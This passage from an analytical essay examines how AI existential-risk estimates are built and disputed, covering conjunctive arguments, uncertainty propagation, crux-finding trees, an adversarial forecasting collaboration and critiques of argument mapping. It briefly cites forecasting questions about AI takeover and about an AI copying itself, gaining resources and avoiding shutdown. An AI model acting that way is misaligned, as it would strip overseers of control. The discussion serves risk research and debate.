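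However, a conjunction for survival can exaggerate the risk for the same reason that a conjunction for catastrophe can understate it. As Carlsmith pointed out, Soares's 22.5% is based on the assumption that humanity is doomed if any one of the three conditions fails. People might survive with only 15 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Many experts think humanity could plausibly survive without a plan, a possibility that lists of necessary conditions tend to leave out.

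Carlsmith's general reply is that some claims really are conjunctive. The chance that someone will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny, however many steps the forecaster uses. He thinks forecasters should divide an argument where its real uncertainties lie, and add a separate premise for any factor that links several others, such as very fast AI progress or general incompetence in society's response. This seems right, but it doesn't settle which outcome to frame as the conjunction. Someone who expects many reckless developers and few chances to recover has good reason to treat survival, rather than catastrophe, as the conjunction, so the choice of framing already reflects an opinion about the risk.

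### The 2023 model and uncertainty about the inputs

MTAIR turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive Analytica model, which the team presented in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023). A user sets six sliders or loads a reviewer's answers, and the software multiplies the probabilities. The model also includes an outside view, which means judging a prediction by how similar predictions have fared instead of by examining its steps.

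The team suggests five comparisons. One tends to raise the risk estimate, because humans displaced other species and so a more capable "second species" might displace humans. Another tends to lower it, because past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong, perhaps because forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster. The other three concern the record of long-range futurism, the record of predictions about transformative technology, and whether this century is likely to be the most important in history.

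The user decides how much risk these comparisons imply and how much weight they deserve. The outside view has a fixed weight of 1, so giving Carlsmith's argument a weight of 3 makes it count three times as much. A simple weighted average would then combine 5% from the premises and 1% from the outside view into 4%. Participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights, which would give 3%. Carlsmith had already tried to allow for the poor record of such predictions when choosing his probabilities, so blending them with an outside view partly repeats that adjustment.

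The model can also include meta-uncertainty by replacing each premise's single probability with a spread that matches the variation in the reviewers' answers, then drawing values from that spread repeatedly. This explains two figures in the post that seem to conflict, 9.15% and about 1%. The post labels 9.15% as the reviewers' median, but it is almost certainly the product of their median answers to the six premises, which is about 9% based on their published numbers. The median of the totals they gave is just under 3%. The 1% figure is the median result when the model draws the six values independently from their spreads.

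Froolow, a pseudonymous writer with a background in health economics, had earlier used a similar calculation to argue that uncertainty about the inputs "dissolves" much of the risk. When many probabilities are multiplied together, a single low one is enough to make the product low, so most combinations of plausible inputs give a low result. From a survey of 42 people, Froolow concluded that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not below 3%.

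A smaller example shows why this result is not a reason to lower the estimate of overall risk. Suppose an argument has two premises, and each is equally likely to deserve a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. If the two are independent, the four equally likely products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their median is 0.09 and their mean is 0.25. If each premise had a probability of exactly 0.5, the product would also be 0.25, so the uncertainty lowers the median but not the mean.

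The mean is what matters for the chance of catastrophe. Someone who doesn't know which of the four cases is real has to average over them, and the 0.81 case contributes most of the danger. A formula shows when the average changes:

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x,y)

Here E is the mean, and the covariance, cov(x,y), is positive if x tends to be high when y is high. If the premises are independent, their covariance is zero and the mean of their product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they always move together, the product is either 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 or 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the covariance of 0.16 raises the mean to 0.41.

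Listing the conditions for survival instead of catastrophe creates the same illusion in the other direction, and ignorance can't make the world both safer and more dangerous. If survival requires two things, and each is equally likely to deserve a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, the median chance of survival is 0.09 and catastrophe looks 91% likely.

Froolow's method came from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have detected no alien civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. Uncertainty changes the answer there because the question is the probability that the number of other civilisations is below one, which depends on the low end of the spread. The risk of catastrophe depends on the mean instead. Still, Froolow's result supports one of the essay's recommendations. If the true risk is probably either very low or very high, it is worth spending much more on finding out which.

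Drawing each premise independently also leaves out any correlation between them, and the 2023 post acknowledges that the covariances are probably not zero. The reviewers' answers suggest that they are positive. Nine reviewers, excluding Soares, gave a figure for every premise. Multiplying each reviewer's answers and then averaging the nine products gives about 11%. Averaging the answers to each premise first, and then multiplying the averages, gives under 6%. The totals differ because reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. Kokotajlo and Lifland account for nearly three-quarters of the higher figure, so a different group of reviewers could easily have produced a much smaller gap.

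## Whether these exercises locate or reduce disagreement

Carlsmith's reviewers gave different numbers for almost every premise, but a list of their answers doesn't show which differences matter most. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a probability tree that identifies these differences for any two people. *We made a map of the doom debate* (Sean Herrington, May 2026) describes how the software puts one person's value into the other's tree and recalculates the total. A larger change in the total means that the difference is a bigger crux of their disagreement.

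Suppose A thinks there is a 0.5 chance that advanced AI will be misaligned, and a 0.2 chance of a takeover if it is. A's overall probability of such a takeover is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. B puts both probabilities at 0.1, which gives an overall probability of 0.01.

| | A's total moves from 10% to | B's total moves from 1% to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting the other's value for misalignment | 2% | 5% |
| Adopting the other's value for takeover | 5% | 2% |

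Misalignment is the bigger crux for both. These changes aren't shares of the disagreement, because A's two changes add up to 13 percentage points and the gap is only nine. Ratios work better. A's total is ten times B's because A's value for misalignment is five times B's and A's value for takeover is twice B's.

The software also measures how sensitive a total is to each value, which can give a different ranking. A's total is more sensitive to the value for takeover, because raising it by one percentage point adds 0.5 points to the total, while raising the value for misalignment by one point adds 0.2. Misalignment still matters more to the dispute, because A and B are 40 points apart on it and only 10 points apart on takeover.

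Settling a crux can widen the gap between two people's estimates. If A had answered 0.5 and 0.1 (5%) and B had answered 0.1 and 0.2 (2%), accepting B's 0.2 for takeover would raise A's estimate to 10% and widen the gap from 3 to 8 percentage points.

None of this helps if the tree contains the wrong questions. Its branches divide possible futures by whether AI makes the danger worse, whether the danger comes mainly from one AI or several, whether a single dangerous AI has an internal model of the danger, and whether it expects the danger to happen. Several readers of the post said their own cruxes were missing. One called the question about internal models "basically irrelevant" and wanted questions about how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will take extinction seriously. Another thought the most important issues were a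 possible treaty banning powerful AI and the difficulty of alignment.

The team replied that the tree also has to cover simple systems, such as a missile detector that could start a nuclear war without understanding what it was doing. They said some parts of a shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others. They had wanted branches that people of any worldview could accept, but such branches guarantee only that the probabilities add up. If someone is pessimistic because they expect no treaty, their estimates will be higher on several branches, and the software will report several modest disagreements instead of the underlying one about a treaty.

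### The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, asking opponents to find their own cruxes. In an adversarial collaboration, each side learns to describe the other's views fairly, and both agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

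The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved the concerned group. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls, most of them with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

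They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study counted only human extinction, or at least a million years with fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI permanently ruled billions of people would not count, although it could satisfy Carlsmith's final premise.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%). The debate may have contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments had begun to respond to AI in the months after GPT-4 came out.

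Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's argument that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Soares and Carlsmith had differed in much the same way over which outcome to treat as a conjunction.

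### The cruxes they found

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. The team turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for longer forecasts. It scored each question by the average percentage of a person's uncertainty about catastrophe that the answer would remove, with 100% meaning all of it.

The sceptics' best question, at 1.15%, was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. The concerned group's best, at 2.43%, was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Both questions were about whether people like the group's own members would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question about alignment researchers said the answer would make no difference to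 them. Both groups expected the answer to be no. That would make the concerned group more worried and leave most sceptics' views unchanged, so it would probably widen the gap between the groups.

After that, the sceptics cared most about whether technology capable of killing everyone was coming. The concerned group cared about war between major powers, and about whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Several popular topics, including faster US economic growth and compulsory testing of AI systems, scored zero for the median member of each group.

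The METR question narrowed the gap between the groups the most. One typical pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, started at 0.2% and 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap. If it did not, Blake would stay just below 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%. Both thought METR probably would not find them. On average, the answer would close about 5% of the gap between the two, or roughly one percentage point.

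Even after eight weeks of searching, the team couldn't have found a crux with a large expected change for the sceptics, because their starting estimates were so low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. A question can therefore score low even if an unlikely answer to it would matter a lot. The team also asked about each crux separately, so the study doesn't show how much several surprises together would change anyone's estimate.

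Most of the questions resolve in 2030, so nobody can yet say which group forecast better. The public data set, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, contains the forecasts but no outcomes. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve early only if the answer is yes, but the METR question would narrow the gap mainly if the answer is no. Even a yes might not settle much because, as one sceptic pointed out, an AI could have all three abilities in a very weak form.

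In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems have already reached gold-medal scores, so both groups' forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' by more. It is unclear how much this should affect trust in their forecasts for 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute raises the same question about the results due in 2030.

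### Agreement about the longer term

The groups agreed much more when the team asked about a wider range of harms and a longer period. The wider range included AI halving the human population or reducing average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Median estimate | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the wider range of harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
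| Any of the wider range within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Including more harms accounts for most of the convergence if the difference is measured as a ratio, reducing it from 170-fold to about fivefold. In percentage points, however, including them widens the gap from 20 to 27, and the gap falls to 10 only over the longer period.

Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics thought that AI would struggle with physical work, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore located much of the disagreement in what happens after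 AI becomes highly capable, which is also where the superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith.

Participants also disagreed within their own groups. Across both groups, ten thought a year of world economic growth above 15% before 2070 would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was coming. Debating how likely such growth is, as people often do, would not reduce the disagreement among these participants.

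The outcome was fairly typical of adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, found that the projects more often led to a deeper understanding of the problem than to a clear winner. The survey covered only people who had completed a project, so its findings may be too favourable.

### Whether splitting a question improves the estimate

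Even if splitting a question helps people find their disagreement, it may not give a more accurate answer. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, an organisation that models risks from AI, debated this online with a critic in 2026. SaferAI had estimated the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success and the harm each would do. It asked experts narrow questions, such as how likely a certain kind of attacker, helped by an AI of a given ability, would be to complete one step of an attack. The critic preferred to describe the AI system to the experts and ask how much damage they expected in a year.

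The critic's main worry was that the parts affect each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 100 attacks a year, 10% succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage, for a total of $10 million. If AI doubles the success rate and nothing else changes, the damage rises to $20 million. But easier profits may attract more criminals, and if the number of attacks also doubles, the damage reaches $40 million. Defenders might then spend more on security and reduce the damage. An expert answering the broad question can take all this into account, whereas SaferAI's model treated the parts as independent.

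Kryś replied that experts found narrow questions easier to think about and agree on. With a broad question, they might disagree only because they were imagining different attacks. Kryś also cited research suggesting that people give better estimates when they break a problem into parts, but acknowledged that the research was old and might not apply to these models.

The critic didn't accept that agreement on the parts was an advantage. If experts agree about every part and still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and a model chosen by the organisers will hide that disagreement. This seems right, and applies equally to Carlsmith's premises. Kryś conceded that letting experts interpret a broad question in their own ways might usefully average over many assumptions, and that SaferAI hadn't tested this. But SaferAI also wanted its models to show which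 part of the risk to reduce, which a direct estimate doesn't do.

SaferAI hopes eventually to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to check the detailed ones. This could reveal inconsistencies, as it did for Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, whose answers on the individual premises implied a lower risk than his overall estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Kryś co-wrote following a workshop with 22 experts, lists how finely to divide a model, how to question experts and how to validate their answers as unsolved problems. Nobody can specify in advance how a general-purpose AI might fail, as nuclear engineers usually can for a reactor.

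A more basic objection is that a single probability hides how little people know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possible stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Reporting both figures would distinguish people with good evidence for a moderate risk from those with hardly any evidence. The MTAIR team's spreads of values serve a similar purpose, but they still require someone to say how likely each value is.

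### The case against argument maps

Scott Alexander, a blogger who also awards grants, rejects the whole approach in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (2026) and turns down every proposal to map arguments or "solve debate". One of his examples is a map in which "lockdowns hurt the economy" supports "lockdowns are bad". Even if the premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow until someone estimates the size of the harm, compares it with the benefits and decides whose interests count. Somebody who opposes lockdowns on civil-rights grounds may not care about those answers. Alexander also thinks that arguments rarely depend on a false fact, and that people who have to give up a false claim usually argue from other reasons instead.

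These objections are strongest against simple maps of premises and conclusions, since hypothesis maps and numbered premises already use probability instead of proof. But Alexander also recalls a panel discussion about why people disagree over AI risk, an example that is harder to handle with either method. The panel's best answer was that some people trust a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrust such arguments and assume that things rarely change very fast. Neither side has a fact wrong or has committed a fallacy.

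Rosenberg and colleagues found the same division between their two groups. MTAIR's 2023 model includes it as a setting for how much weight to give the premises relative to the outside view, but such a setting gives nobody a reason to change the weight they chose.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about which group has the stronger case. One suspected the concerned group of special pleading unless it also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the sceptics by default. The first accepted this but still thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too. That failure would be stronger evidence if those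 records covered events decades away, but most of what researchers know about forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years.

Another objection is that people can't write down much of what their judgements rest on. In an online discussion of argument mapping, one commenter said that "limits to legibility", rather than a shortage of maps, were holding back clarity about AI safety. Cotra's "mental alchemy" describes the same difficulty. If so, a map will mostly contain the reasons that are easy to state, and two people could work through all of them without reaching the one that divides them. The adversarial collaboration is consistent with this explanation, but also with the participants having been stubborn.

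### Maps for onlookers

Jamie Joyce, who runs the Society Library, a non-profit that maps public debates, accepts much of Alexander's case. In the Society Library's *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, which Joyce had the AI model Claude rewrite in Alexander's style, Joyce agrees that no map will move someone who doesn't want to change their mind. Joyce thinks maps are for people outside the argument, such as a councillor who has to vote tomorrow and hasn't read the research.

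Joyce also thinks that Alexander's questions about lockdowns belong on the map, each with its own evidence and counterarguments. The Society Library's map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, a Californian nuclear power plant, contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references. It took about 8,000 hours of research and was still unfinished when the grant ran out. A councillor could not read all of that by tomorrow either, so the organisation turns its maps into briefings and decision models. Joyce lists a mediator, a senator and AI companies among those who have asked for its work, which is evidence of demand but not that the work improved anyone's decisions.

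Leverage Research studied argument mapping in the early 2010s and published a negative report in 2020. Harrison Durland replies to it in *Response to Leverage's research report on “argument mapping”*. By Durland's account, Leverage was looking for improvements of 10 to 100 times in how well groups reach consensus. Durland thinks even a 10% improvement would be enormously valuable on important questions. Durland also criticises Leverage for relying on formal logic, testing vague topics such as "Whether the world needs saving", and omitting Kialo, a popular debate-mapping website.

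Durland mainly criticizes Leverage for ignoring the audience. Researchers who have staked their reputations on a view may never give it up, but a funder could use a map to check whether they had answered a particular objection. Researchers who know that funders can check may also admit mistakes sooner. This is plausible, but Durland offers no measurements.

There is better evidence that learning to make maps improves reasoning. Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, in *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, cite studies that tested university students and intelligence analysts before and after training and found a benefit. Some used comparison groups, and others compared the gains with those in earlier research. But they tested individuals' reasoning, not whether people agreed or made accurate forecasts. Two people could both do better on such a test and still disagree about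 whether METR will find dangerous abilities by 2030, or what it would mean if it did.
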